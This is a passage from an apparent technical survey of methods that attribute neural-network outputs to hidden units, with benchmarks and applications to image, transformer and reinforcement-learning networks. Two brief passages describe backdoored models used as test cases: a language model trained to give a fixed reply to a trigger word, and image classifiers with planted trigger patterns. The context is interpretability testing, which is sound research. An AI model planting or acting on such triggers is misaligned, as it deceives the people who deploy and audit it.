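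The other methods' errors in the first layer lie within 1% of one another, which further limits the conclusion. Gradient times difference uses a single gradient and fails when the output saturates, yet it did as well as conductance, which is designed to handle saturation. Either this network rarely saturated, or most of the error came from interactions that all these methods miss. Either way, the experiment hardly tests the main advantage of path methods. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from the tie and advise against gradient times difference in most situations. They also report errors in units of the class score, not as a share of the actual change, so readers can rank the methods but can't tell whether any of them predicts well.

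Conductance at ten steps took 37 times as long as DeepLIFT, although, judging by the number of passes, it should have taken less than ten times as long. Going from 10 to 100 steps only doubled the runtime, which suggests that much of the time was overhead. Shrikumar and colleagues processed one image per batch and note that better batching would help.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) ran a larger test of this kind in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They repeatedly set the weights of a random 5% of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters to zero and correlated the predicted outputs with the actual ones. Scores from removing one filter at a time reached a correlation of 0.34, and conductance and internal influence did worse. Their method, COAR, reached 0.65 by fitting a linear regression to the results of 100,000 random removals. It is surprising that a plain sum of scores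 predicts the outputs this well in a network with so many interactions.

### Removal and retention curves

Removal and retention curves test the ranking of the units. For a removal curve, we replace the top-ranked unit, then the top two, and so on, and plot the target. For a retention curve, we keep only the top-ranked units and replace all the others. With a good ranking, the removal curve falls quickly and the retention curve rises quickly. Neither curve can detect scores of the wrong size, since doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

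Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters from an image classifier in order of conductance, and the predicted class changed after 3.7 filters on average. When they instead removed the ten filters with the highest internal influence, the predicted class changed for only 5 of 100 images.

Both curves are necessary when units are redundant. In the two-unit example, h1 would appear to do everything if only the retention curve were drawn, and nothing if only the removal curve were drawn.

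Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, drew both curves for neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in grammatical number, and tested the ranking on 40 new pairs. With relevance patching, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each position in the sentence, were enough for nearly perfect results on both curves. Layer integrated gradients needed more neurons, and ten backward passes where relevance patching needed one. Arora and colleagues call the removal measure "completeness", a different use of the word from the one that means contributions add up.

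A curve means little without something to compare it with. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends comparing against random sets of the same size in both tests and measuring the effect on other behaviours. The second check is needed because removing a unit that everything depends on will damage any target. But random sets are easy to beat. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) ranks components of a Llama model by several methods and measures the model's confidence in its answer. Removing random components left a confidence of 19.8, and restoring random ones brought it to 27.6. Ranking attention heads by the size of their activations gave 0.7 and 93.4. A new method should therefore also beat an activation ranking, even though activations were almost useless as a guide to single filters in Dhamdhere and colleagues' image classifier.

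### Circular tests

Tests that replace units with a fixed value favour methods that assume the same value. When Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off filters one at a time, gradient times activation predicted the fall in score with a correlation of 0.92, even better than conductance did. But gradient times activation estimates the effect of this kind of removal, and they acknowledge that the test artificially favours it. In the two-unit example, its estimates would match the test results perfectly, and both would miss the units' joint effect.

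COAR has a similar advantage because it learns from random removals and is then tested on more of them. As in the comparison with Neuron Shapley, conductance's poor result in a removal test does not show that it divides the difference from reference wrongly.

Some tests avoid replacement. Dhamdhere and colleagues used each method to select a few filters for a set of five classes, then trained a simple classifier on those filters alone. With five filters, the average accuracy over four sets of classes was 69% for conductance, 57% for gradient times activation, 49% for internal influence and 47% for activation. This reverses the order of the top two methods in the removal test. This test also has a weakness, because the network may never use the information a filter carries about a class.

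Replacement can also push the network into unfamiliar states, and the best-scoring units may then be the ones that work well in those states. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often a retention test goes wrong for this reason. They took known circuits for 14 tasks, swapped some parts for others, and compared pairs of circuits of equal size. A circuit is a set of components and connections that supposedly carries out a task. The retention test measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full network's. They then checked the circuits' answers on new prompts.

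When the replaced connections carried signals from other prompts, the retention test ranked the circuit with worse answers higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. When they carried zeros instead, the rate reached 53% on a task about completing a range of years and 70% in two small networks with known mechanisms. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 selected errors, which is good evidence that unfamiliar inputs contribute to the problem. However, the check on new prompts also used signals from other prompts, which puts a test that uses zeros at a disadvantage.

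A partial remedy is to compute scores with one reference and test them with another. Arora and colleagues computed scores relative to a paired sentence, then tested them by replacing each neuron's activation with its mean, so no method could do well just because its reference matched the replacement used in the test.

### Benchmarks for input scores

If researchers build the network themselves, they can compare scores with a known answer. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, wrote small networks by hand, each with one kind of behaviour, and paired them with artificial data. The table gives the mean squared error of four methods on 1,000 cases, averaged over five trials:

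| Behaviour | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients | Shapley sampling | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logical "or" | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 3.287 |
| A category changes a variable's weight | 0 | 0 | 0.073 | 0 |
| One input cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.175 |

The last row confirms that methods relying on slopes miss inputs that cancel each other out. The DeepLIFT column comes from Captum, which offers only the Rescale rule, so DeepLIFT might have done better with the RevealCancel rule. The Shapley value's error in the third row may come from a difference in convention, because Lee and colleagues mostly define the right answer by setting inputs to a reference of zero, whereas the Shapley value splits the effect of every interaction among the inputs involved.

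The benchmark also exposed a bug in Captum's implementation of DeepLIFT. In one network, some inputs add the same amount to every class score, which doesn't change the probabilities. Captum still gave these inputs large contributions, with an error of 62.9. Shrikumar and colleagues had recommended subtracting the mean over classes when explaining scores, but Captum subtracted it when explaining probabilities. Moving this step to the right place reduced the error to 0.

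Lee and colleagues concede that results on handwritten networks may not carry over to trained ones, so they also trained a language model to give a fixed reply whenever a trigger word appeared. Removing words one at a time put all the attribution on the trigger, Shapley sampling put 67% there, and integrated gradients put only 4%. Lee and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients scored low because it follows a straight path between two words, and nothing meaningful lies halfway. In a version of the model that responded to the trigger less reliably, every method scored below 8%.

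The backdoor-based benchmark by Yang and colleagues uses image classifiers that predict a false class when a picture contains a trigger pattern. Because the trigger is known, it can be used to check pixel scores. The test takes a picture containing the trigger and replaces its highest-scoring pixels with the same pixels from the clean original. If the attribution method has found the trigger, the classifier's score for the false class should fall and its score for the true class should recover. Yang and colleagues reject two common tests. Blanking out pixels creates unfamiliar images, and retraining the network on such images tests a different network from the one explained.

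Yang and colleagues compared nine methods on three image collections. Path methods did best on traffic signs and gave the most consistent results across collections, while gradient methods did best on small photographs of objects. Methods that build their maps from a late layer's channels generally did worst. Making the trigger more visible did not make it easier to find. They left out DeepLIFT and relevance propagation, saying that these methods break axioms such as completeness and implementation invariance, but DeepLIFT does satisfy completeness.

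### Benchmarks for unit scores

Scores for internal components can also be checked against known answers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes two sources of these answers. Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, so the program determines what each part does. InterpBench provides more realistic transformers with known circuits.

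Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, combined a known-answer network with retention tests on four ordinary language models. The tasks were completing sentences with the right name, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions. At ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, they kept the top-ranked connections and gave the rest their activations from a paired input. For each size they computed

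f = (m(kept) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

where m is the score of the right answer minus that of the paired input's answer. The error is the average distance of f from 1 over all sizes. For the known-answer network, they instead measured how often a connection that belongs to the circuit outranks one that does not, which should happen half the time by chance.

| Method | Known-answer network (higher is better) | Error, GPT-2 small, names | Error, Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic |
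|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Activation patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | not tested |
| Attribution patching, paired input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Path integral between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Attribution patching, whole units | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Path integral, whole units | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

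The two middle versions of attribution patching show how strongly circularity can affect test results. In GPT-2, where the test replaces activations with those from a paired input, scores computed with paired inputs have about a tenth of the error of scores computed with means. In the known-answer network, where checking the answer requires no replacement, scores computed with means do slightly better. Mueller and colleagues expected paired inputs to do better on the retention tests because they match the test conditions, and add that these pairs also isolate the relevant behaviour more precisely.

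Activation patching measures the effect of each connection exactly. It had the lowest error on GPT-2 but did worse than chance on the known-answer network. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that the effects of connections measured one at a time may not predict their combined effect.

Only the methods in the last two rows score units. Their errors are high partly because keeping a unit counts as keeping all its outgoing connections, which makes every set of units look large, but comparing the two methods with each other is still fair. Integrating gradients gave a lower error than attribution patching in 10 of the 11 combinations of model and task, so saturation seems to matter in real language models.

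A follow-up competition added eight methods from three teams. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team got good results by averaging the scores of four existing methods. Another team recomputed the scores on resampled data and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign. In several tests, this second method's error was equal to or slightly lower than the best earlier one, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it was 0.45, compared with 0.13 for the path integral between activations. In 2026, Arora and colleagues found that relevance patching was the best attribution method on the benchmark.

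### Randomising weights and labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes training a second network on the same inputs with shuffled labels. This network can memorise its training data but learns no real connection between, say, a scan and a diagnosis. If its explanations look the same as the original network's, the original explanations can't have reflected that connection.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a related comparison as a routine statistical test. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on networks with the same architecture but random weights, and accepts a finding only if it is stronger in the trained network than chance would explain. When applied to probing, which looks for information in activations, the test eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the reported effect sizes.

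A sound attribution method will correctly divide a network's output among its units even if the network's weights are random. Comparing a trained network with random ones therefore tests claims based on the scores, such as that a few channels account for most of a class score. If the scores are just as concentrated in random networks, the concentration comes from the architecture and not from anything the network learned. Binder and colleagues objected that noisy methods can also pass this test.

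### Another reference, another method

Another test is to repeat the analysis with a second reference. Arora and colleagues' main findings held when they scored neurons relative to zero instead of a paired sentence. Consistent findings don't prove that the scores are correct, because the scores can be wrong in the same way with both references.

Disagreement between methods is a warning sign, but it often means that the methods measure different things. When Koenen and Wright compared several methods on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the methods often ranked the variables differently within a case. But for a given variable, the scores from most of the methods were correlated across cases. So the first thing to check is whether all the methods used the same reference and target.

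Reference-based methods that use the same reference agree when the later layers are linear, so disagreement between them means that units saturate, cancel or act as backups for one another. Removing the units, alone and together, can show which. Agreement is weaker evidence, especially when both methods miss the same effects, as DeepLIFT and integrated gradients do in Lee and colleagues' network with cancelling inputs.

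## Use in vision networks

Pictures make hidden units easier to study than most data do, because a researcher can look at what a high-scoring unit responded to. To find the channels that an image classifier relies on for a class, researchers typically go through six steps:

1. Choose a layer. Later layers, whose channels tend to respond to parts of objects, are easier to interpret.
2. Compute a contribution for every position in every channel, with the class score as the target.
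3. Add up each channel's contributions over all positions.
4. Repeat this for many images of the class and average each channel's totals.
5. For the highest-ranking channels, look at the images in which they contributed most.
6. Remove those channels and measure accuracy on new images, both of this class and of others.

The last step can mislead when one channel can make up for the loss of another, as with h1 and h2 in the two-unit example. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) distinguishes how much a channel's activity indicates about the class from how well other channels in the same layer can replace it. A removal test mixes these two properties.

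### Summing over positions

Step 3 loses information when a channel raises the class score in one part of the picture and lowers it in another. Suppose two channels have four positions each:

| Contributions at the four positions | Total | Positive part | Negative part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, −4, 0 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The two channels have equal totals, but the first has three times the positive effect and also a large negative effect. It might respond to dark curves, which support "car" at the wheels and count against it among the trees. Separating the positive and negative effects before summing them preserves this difference. Melander and colleagues describe that order in their main text, but a formula in their supplement splits the total after summing, which would give the first channel a positive total of 2 and a negative total of 0.

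Averaging over images can cancel effects in the same way. A channel that contributes 3 in half of the images and −3 in the rest has an average contribution of 0, so it helps to report the average absolute value too.

### Conductance in Inception

Dhamdhere and colleagues used conductance to score the 5,484 filters of an Inception network with 1,000 classes. For each image, 5 to 10 filters accounted for the classification. In the removal test from the previous section, the predicted class changed within ten removals for 97 of the 100 images and within 16 for all of them.

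Some filters mattered for many classes. One in an early layer responded had high conductance for glare, and one in a middle layer had high conductance for red regions. Others were more specialised. A filter that ranked high for meerkats also had high conductance for a picture of a titi, a small monkey, and one that ranked high for cheeseburgers also had high conductance for a picture of a bagel. These resemblances are plausible, but a few selected pictures aren't enough to establish what a filter does in general.

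The previous section also mentioned their test of classifiers trained on only five selected filters. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose the filters by averaging scores over about 30 images per class, and used four sets of classes: dog breeds, water vessels and two random sets. The table shows what happens with more filters. It gives the accuracy on about 20 further images per class, averaged over the four sets:

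| Filters kept | Activation | Internal influence | Gradient times activation | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 49% | 57% | 69% |
| 10 | 49% | 62% | 76% | 82% |
| 15 | 56% | 71% | 80% | 86% |
| 20 | 60% | 73% | 84% | 88% |

Conductance's lead over gradient times activation shrinks from 12 points with five filters to 3 points with 20. Each set has only about 100 test images, so a 3-point gap could be due to chance.

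Similar classes were harder to separate. With 20 filters chosen by conductance, accuracy was 79% for the water vessels and 94% for a random set that included matchsticks, meerkats and toasters. Scoring filters on the contrast between two kinds of boat might have selected better ones.

### Pruning ResNet-152

Lundstrom and colleagues tested whether average conductance separates important units from unimportant ones in ResNet-152, a deep image classifier. They used a black image as the reference and the confidence in the correct class as the target, and averaged each unit's conductance over the training images. Then they set units to zero in order of average conductance and measured accuracy on test images.

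In an early convolutional layer, the network's accuracy quickly collapsed when the highest-ranking units were removed first. Removing the lowest-ranking units first generally preserved accuracy better than removing units at random. But the order made little difference in the fully connected layer just before the output. Lundstrom and colleagues suggest that importance is spread evenly there because the network has to recognise 1,000 classes.

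Their experiment on a single class supports this explanation. When they averaged conductance over photographs of lemons only, accuracy on lemons fell quickly as they removed the top-ranked units from either layer. So the units of the last hidden layer do differ in importance, but mostly for particular classes, and averaging over all classes hides these differences.

They also removed the units with the lowest lemon scores first. In the convolutional layer, the network soon became very accurate on lemons, while its accuracy on the median class fell below the level for random removal. A network that answered "lemon" for every picture would also get all the lemons right, so high accuracy on lemons is not enough to conclude that the remaining units form a lemon detector. A test like this should also count false alarms.

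In an earlier study of photographs from a Mars rover, Lundstrom and colleagues broke the averages down by class. They used layer integrated gradients on a smaller network with five classes. One high-ranking neuron raised the score for "distant landscape" and lowered the scores for the other four classes, which helped on pictures of landscapes. On pictures of the sun, it still raised "distant landscape" and slightly lowered "sun", the correct answer. They also listed the top 5% of neurons for each class, and most of these neurons appeared on only one list.

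The patch version of conductance allows a narrower question. Lundstrom and colleagues took a photograph with two traffic lights, drew a box around the right-hand one and ranked the units of a convolutional layer by how much of the box's effect they carried. They then removed the top 1% and recomputed the pixel scores:

| Units removed | Confidence | Where the pixel scores were highest |
|---|---|---|
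| None | 0.981 | The right-hand light |
| Top 1% for the box | 0.996 | The left-hand light |
| Top 1% for the whole picture | 0.939 | Scattered, with positive and negative scores mixed |

The right-hand and left-hand lights resemble h1 and h2 in the two-unit example, since either is enough for a confident answer. Confidence stayed high until about half of the units were removed. The test shows that the box ranking finds different units from the ranking for the whole picture, and that these units carried the effect of one object. The pixel scores alone would be less convincing evidence because they come from the same family of methods as the ranking, but the confidence is an independent measurement.

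### CODEC: groups of channels

Ranking channels one by one does not show which of them work together. In CODEC (contribution decomposition), Melander and colleagues look for groups of channels that contribute to the output in the same images. They start from the ResNet-50 scores mentioned in the first section, which they computed on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images using integrated gradients with ten steps. Their supplement covers both layer integrated gradients and conductance. They see an advantage in conductance because it allows each channel's score to be divided exactly among the pixels.

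Scoring 16 layers took 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.3 hours for a variant of gradient times activation. The scoring used ten steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found necessary for inputs, so the contributions may not add up exactly.

To measure how unevenly the n channels share the work, Melander and colleagues used the Hoyer index. If c_i is the contribution of channel i, the index is

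(√n − Σ_i |c_i| / √(Σ_i c_i²)) / (√n − 1)

The index is 0 if all channels contribute equally and 1 if a single channel makes the entire contribution. Four channels with contributions of 3, 1, 0 and 0 have an index of 0.74. By this measure, contributions were more concentrated than activations at every layer, and they became more concentrated with depth.

In early layers, channels with a large positive effect usually also had a large negative effect. In later layers the two became less and less correlated, and more channels had mainly one kind of effect. Simple totals are therefore least reliable in early layers. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels subtract the information that neighbouring parts of a picture share, as some cells in the eye do. A simpler possibility is that edges occur both in the object and in its surroundings.

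To find the groups, they trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer. This is a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few building blocks. Here the input is a list c of one image's channel contributions. An encoder turns it into a list z of loadings and sets all loadings below a threshold to zero. The rebuilt list is

ĉ = Dz

Each column of D is a mode, a fixed pattern of weights over the channels. Training minimises the squared difference between c and ĉ. Melander and colleagues usually allowed three times as many modes as channels and used a threshold of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a mode is either off or almost fully on. With three channels and the modes (5, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 4), an image with both modes on gives a rebuilt list of about (5, 3, 4).

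The modes accounted for about 85% of the variance in the contributions. They describe only how channels raise the target, because Melander and colleagues left out the negative contributions at this stage.

### Removing the "black widow" channels

The autoencoder received no class labels, but many of its modes matched classes. Melander and colleagues checked this by correlating each mode's loadings with each of the 1,000 classes. Modes matched classes better than single channels did, and in the middle layers, modes of contributions matched them better than modes of activations did.

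They then used the modes to choose which channels to remove. For the class "black widow", a spider, they took the two best-matching modes and removed the 2% of channels with the largest weights. Accuracy dropped sharply on black widows and hardly changed on other classes. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could classify black widows and almost nothing else, although this result needs the same check for false alarms as the lemon experiment.

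The method also worked for a category the network has no label for. Melander and colleagues summed all the modes that correlated with pictures of dogs of any breed. Removing this combined mode's channels in late layers eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs and left the other classes largely intact.

In a comparison across all 1,000 classes, removals based on contribution modes needed fewer channels to disable a class and did less damage to other classes than removals based on an autoencoder trained on activations. This is good evidence that how later layers use a channel matters for choosing what to remove, and that activity alone is a poorer guide.

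The comparison does not show how much the grouping itself adds, because the published removals do not include a plain ranking of channels by their average contribution to the class. The modes and the tests also use the same 50,000 images, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new images. This applies to both kinds of mode, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

### Tracing channels back to the picture

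A channel's score does not show what the channel responded to in a particular image. To find out, Melander and colleagues follow the gradient from the output back to the pixels through only the channels of one mode. They multiply the resulting sensitivities by the pixel values and use the result as a mask over the photograph. Two modes in a middle layer that both correlated with "violin" highlighted different things, such as shiny wood and hands, and each highlighted similar things in pictures of other classes. The score for "violin" therefore seems to come from parts that the network also uses for other classes.

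Grad-CAM combines the channels' grids into a single heatmap. It weights each channel by its average gradient, so saturation can make the heatmap unreliable. Lucas and colleagues replace the gradient with its integral along the path the activations follow, which makes each weight the channel's conductance averaged over positions. They report that the resulting heatmaps focus better on the object and are numerically more stable.

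### Channels that respond to what is missing

Looking at the images behind a channel shows what excites it but not what suppresses it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied suppression in three ImageNet classifiers. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner. The patch came either from a random picture or from the pictures that activated the channel least:

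| Patch | Mean activation, VGG19 | Mean activation, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Random patches had little effect, so the large drops can't come from pasting something into the picture alone. In the examples Hesse and colleagues examined, channels that supported one dog breed were often suppressed by features of a similar breed. One channel supported "Border Collie" and responded negatively to features of a Leonberger.

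Step 4 of the workflow would miss this effect, because photographs of Border Collies rarely contain parts of a Leonberger. Hesse and colleagues recommend also computing the scores for a class on pictures of other classes. Their example is a network that classifies skin lesions, trained on pictures in which every benign lesion appeared next to a colourful patch. After they retrained it with a penalty on using the patch as evidence for "benign", the network still treated the absence of a patch as evidence for "malignant", and recognised only 17% of malignant lesions photographed with a patch. Penalising both uses raised this to 43%.

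### Models of the retina

Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to networks that model the retina. Each network has three layers and predicts how 4 to 17 ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, respond to natural scenes. The first two layers have eight channels each. Earlier work had found that the activity of these hidden units closely tracks recordings from cells inside the retina, even though the networks were not trained on those recordings. An explanation of the network may therefore also help explain the retina.

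Since the network has no classes, Melander and colleagues needed another target. They chose surprisal, −log₂ P(r), where P(r) is the probability of the cells' joint response r. They estimated it from the mean response μ and the covariance matrix Σ, so that it rises with

(r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

This quantity is large when the cells respond in an unusual combination. If two cells nearly always fire together, one firing alone is more surprising than both firing. A unit's contribution is positive if the unit made the joint response more surprising.

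Different modes drove the cells at different moments. Melander and colleagues grouped the cells by the modes that drove them and got the same three groups from both hidden layers. They also computed each cell's instantaneous receptive field, the gradient of its response with respect to the picture. A single mode tended to produce similar receptive fields in different cells. When several modes were active, the receptive field changed with the combination, from a simple spot with a contrasting surround to stripes or textures.

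This offers an explanation for the known puzzle of why a ganglion cell's receptive field changes with the scene, but so far it explains only the model. Testing it would require recording from or silencing the corresponding cells in a real retina.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. Each transformer block adds the outputs of an attention layer and a small fully connected network to the tokens. To apply CODEC to ViT-B, a transformer with 12 blocks, Melander and colleagues treated each position in the list as a channel and summed over the patches.

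Contributions were again concentrated in fewer units than activations were, and removing contribution modes was more selective than removing activation modes, but the effects were weaker than in ResNet-50. One reason is that the tokens bypass each attention layer and fully connected network, so removing one of these entirely lowered performance by only about 10%. Melander and colleagues add that summing over patches may not suit transformers, which lack convolution's built-in treatment of space.

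The transformer also provides the paper's strongest argument against relying on activations, which is that a unit can reliably indicate a class without supporting that class's score. In the tokens and attention layers, activation modes matched the classes more closely than contribution modes did. Yet in the later blocks, removing activation modes from the tokens harmed other classes more than the intended one.

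Noisy gradients are another difficulty. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tests attribution patching on transformers, with each unit's median activation as the reference and the class score minus the mean score as the target. It scores two kinds of unit: the raw numbers in the tokens, and features that sparse autoencoders extract from them. CODEC uses the reverse order, computing contributions first and training the autoencoder on them afterwards. The table gives the share of the target that the selected units preserve when all others are at their medians, averaged over different numbers of units and 1,500 images:

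| Selection in a standard vision transformer | Raw units | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25% | 30% |
| Attribution patching | 23% | 65% |
| Also following connections to units already selected | 26% | 74% |
| Also correcting the gradients | 61% | 94% |

Plain attribution patching did no better than chance on raw units. Correcting the gradients helped greatly in this network, but in CLIP, a transformer trained on captioned images, it raised the figure for raw units only from 30% to 32%. A poor result on a transformer may therefore come from the gradients or the choice of unit, rather than from computation being spread evenly across the network.

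In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) select one neuron per layer from the fully connected parts. Layer by layer, they choose the neuron that most increases a joint score, which they compute by integrating gradients as they raise the selected neurons together from zero. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in one transformer and by 26.5 points in another that had learned by filling in hidden parts of images. Removing the most active neuron in each layer instead changed accuracy by +0.1 and −2.8 points, respectively.

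Their joint score isn't complete, because it multiplies every neuron's activation by the gradients of all the selected neurons. In the two-unit example it would be (2 + 1) × (1/3 + 1/3) = 2, although y rises by only 1. The score can rank groups of neurons, but it doesn't divide the output among them. Wang and colleagues also report that doubling the selected neurons' activations improved accuracy by 2 to 7 points. This confirms that the neurons influence the answer, but the method can't be used to improve a classifier on unlabelled pictures, because they selected the neurons using each picture's correct label.

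Other recent work selects larger groups of units. According to *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), removing the circuits it identifies in a CLIP transformer lowers accuracy by 34 points, while removing the same number of random units lowers it by 0.8. A comparison with the most active units would be a harder test. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) concludes that, in models that answer questions about pictures, many attention heads jointly pass information from the picture to the text. It therefore scores heads by removing many at once, 75% by default. This identified smaller sets of heads that were sufficient than removing only a few at a time.

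Unit attribution can also help choose between networks. Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Specific Task Similarity for Vision-Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance*, describe each task by how much each block of a network contributes on a few unlabelled pictures. They then use the rankings of 48 networks on tasks with similar profiles to predict which will do best on a new task. Because the pictures have no labels, they measure each block's contribution to the length of the vector that the network outputs for a picture.

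They average the absolute values of the conductances within each block. Signed totals would not work, because completeness would make them the same for every block. On 21 datasets, their rankings scored 14.7% higher than those of the best earlier method on a standard measure of ranking quality. However, differences in profile were only weakly correlated with differences in accuracy, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.13 in five networks that they examined closely.

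## Use in control networks

A network that plays a game or steers a car chooses actions that change its later inputs, whereas an image classifier's scores do not. Someone asking why such a control network succeeded may want to know why it chose an action, why its forecast was high or why the game went well. Each question has a different attribution target, and a unit can contribute positively to one target and negatively to another.

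Many of these networks learn by reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent (the network together with whatever it controls) receives a description of the current state, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a number. The return from step t is the sum of all later rewards:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γ R_{t+2} + γ² R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Many networks also output a value estimate, a forecast of the return.

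### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three things to explain about an agent. Behaviour is the probability of an action, the outcome is the agent's expected return, and a prediction is an estimate of that return. The paper's framework, SVERL, computes Shapley values for features of the state, such as a car's speed, rather than for hidden units, but anyone who scores hidden units has to choose among the same three.

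Their main example is a car that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign shows an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles. At the second, it shows an arrow to the left and 2 miles. Each turn costs 1 point and arriving earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would get the car there just as quickly, but turning right at the second takes it off the map and ends the drive. The table gives the contributions of the arrow and the distance:

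| Target | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Outcome: expected return | 0 and 0 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Prediction: estimated return | −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines the turn but makes no difference to the return, because both routes are equally long. At the second, a car that turned at random would get a return of 9 half the time and −1 half the time, averaging 4. The sign raises the average to 9, and its arrow and distance share the increase of 5. For the prediction, the car drives as before and only the forecast changes. A forecaster who couldn't see the sign would guess 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. Seeing the first sign lowers the guess to 8, so both of its features get negative scores.

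A feature's contributions can also have opposite signs within a single state. Beechey and colleagues analyse a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with a two-letter code, where each letter is A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is right, which leaves AB and BA. This clue makes a large positive contribution to the next guess and to the outcome, because the agent needs it to choose well, but a negative contribution to the prediction, because a clue of "none right" would have left only BB and a certain win.

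In noughts and crosses, two perfect players always draw, so the value of every state is zero and no square contributes to the prediction, but the outcome still depends on the squares. When the opponent has two in a row, those two squares get the highest outcome scores, because an agent that didn't see them would fail to block the third square.

### References and hidden units

SVERL's reference comes from the agent's experience. To hide a feature, Beechey and colleagues average the policy over the states that match the remaining features, weighted by how often the agent visits them. In a driving example with two features, the car turns right with probability 0.5 when both are hidden. Either feature alone is enough to identify the junction and raise that probability to 1, so the two features get equal credit.

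The scores would be the same for a car that never used the distance, because an observer could still infer from the distance which junction the car has reached. Beechey and colleagues also discuss drawing the hidden features independently of the visible ones. The unused distance would then get a score of zero, but the calculation would include a right-pointing arrow 2 miles from the destination, which the car never encounters. Replacing a hidden unit's activation is similar to drawing features independently. A unit that no later layer uses gets zero, but some of the resulting combinations of activations may never occur in play.

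For hidden units, the target also limits the choice of method. Value estimates and action scores are outputs of the network, so every method in the earlier sections can explain them. The return depends on the game's responses, and ordinary software can't compute gradients through those. Explaining the return means removing units, playing many games and averaging the returns, which is slow and leaves random error.

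Value and action outputs often share hidden layers, so it is easy to mistake a contribution to one for a contribution to the other. Suppose a unit has an activation of 2 and a reference of 0. It feeds the value estimate with a weight of 3 and the scores for "left" and "right" with a weight of 1 each. It contributes 6 to the value estimate and 2 to each action score, but 0 to the difference between the two scores. The unit raises the value estimate but does not affect whether the agent goes left or right.

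### Value estimates in CoinRun

In 2020, interpretability researchers applied layer integrated gradients to an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava pits to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a level. The game generates every level at random, so the agent can't memorise a route.

The network receives one picture of 64 by 64 pixels at a time. It has no memory, so the game draws the agent's current speed in a corner of the picture. Five convolutional layers and two fully connected layers lead to ten outputs, a value estimate and nine action scores. The agent earns a reward only for collecting the coin, so the value estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step. If the agent is certain to succeed in 100 steps, the value is about 0.90.

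The team explained the value estimate through the 32 channels of the third convolutional layer, where they found channels that respond to whole objects. They integrated from zero activations to the actual ones in ten steps. With all activations at zero, the value estimate was close to its average during play, so the contributions roughly explain why a moment looks better or worse than usual. They called positive contributions "good news" and negative ones "bad news". Because the network has no connections that skip layers, the contributions account for the whole difference between the estimate and its value at zero activations.

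To summarise the 32 channels, the team used non-negative matrix factorisation, which looks for a few patterns that can rebuild a large table by addition alone:

1. Sample a few thousand pictures from the agent's games and compute the contribution of every channel at every position.
2. Build a table with one row for each position in each picture and one column for each channel.
3. Put the positive and negative contributions in separate rows, because the method accepts no negative numbers.
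4. Find a few groups, each a list of non-negative weights over the channels, whose weighted sums come close to the rows. If a group is (2, 0, 1), it rebuilds the row (4, 0, 2) with a weight of 2.

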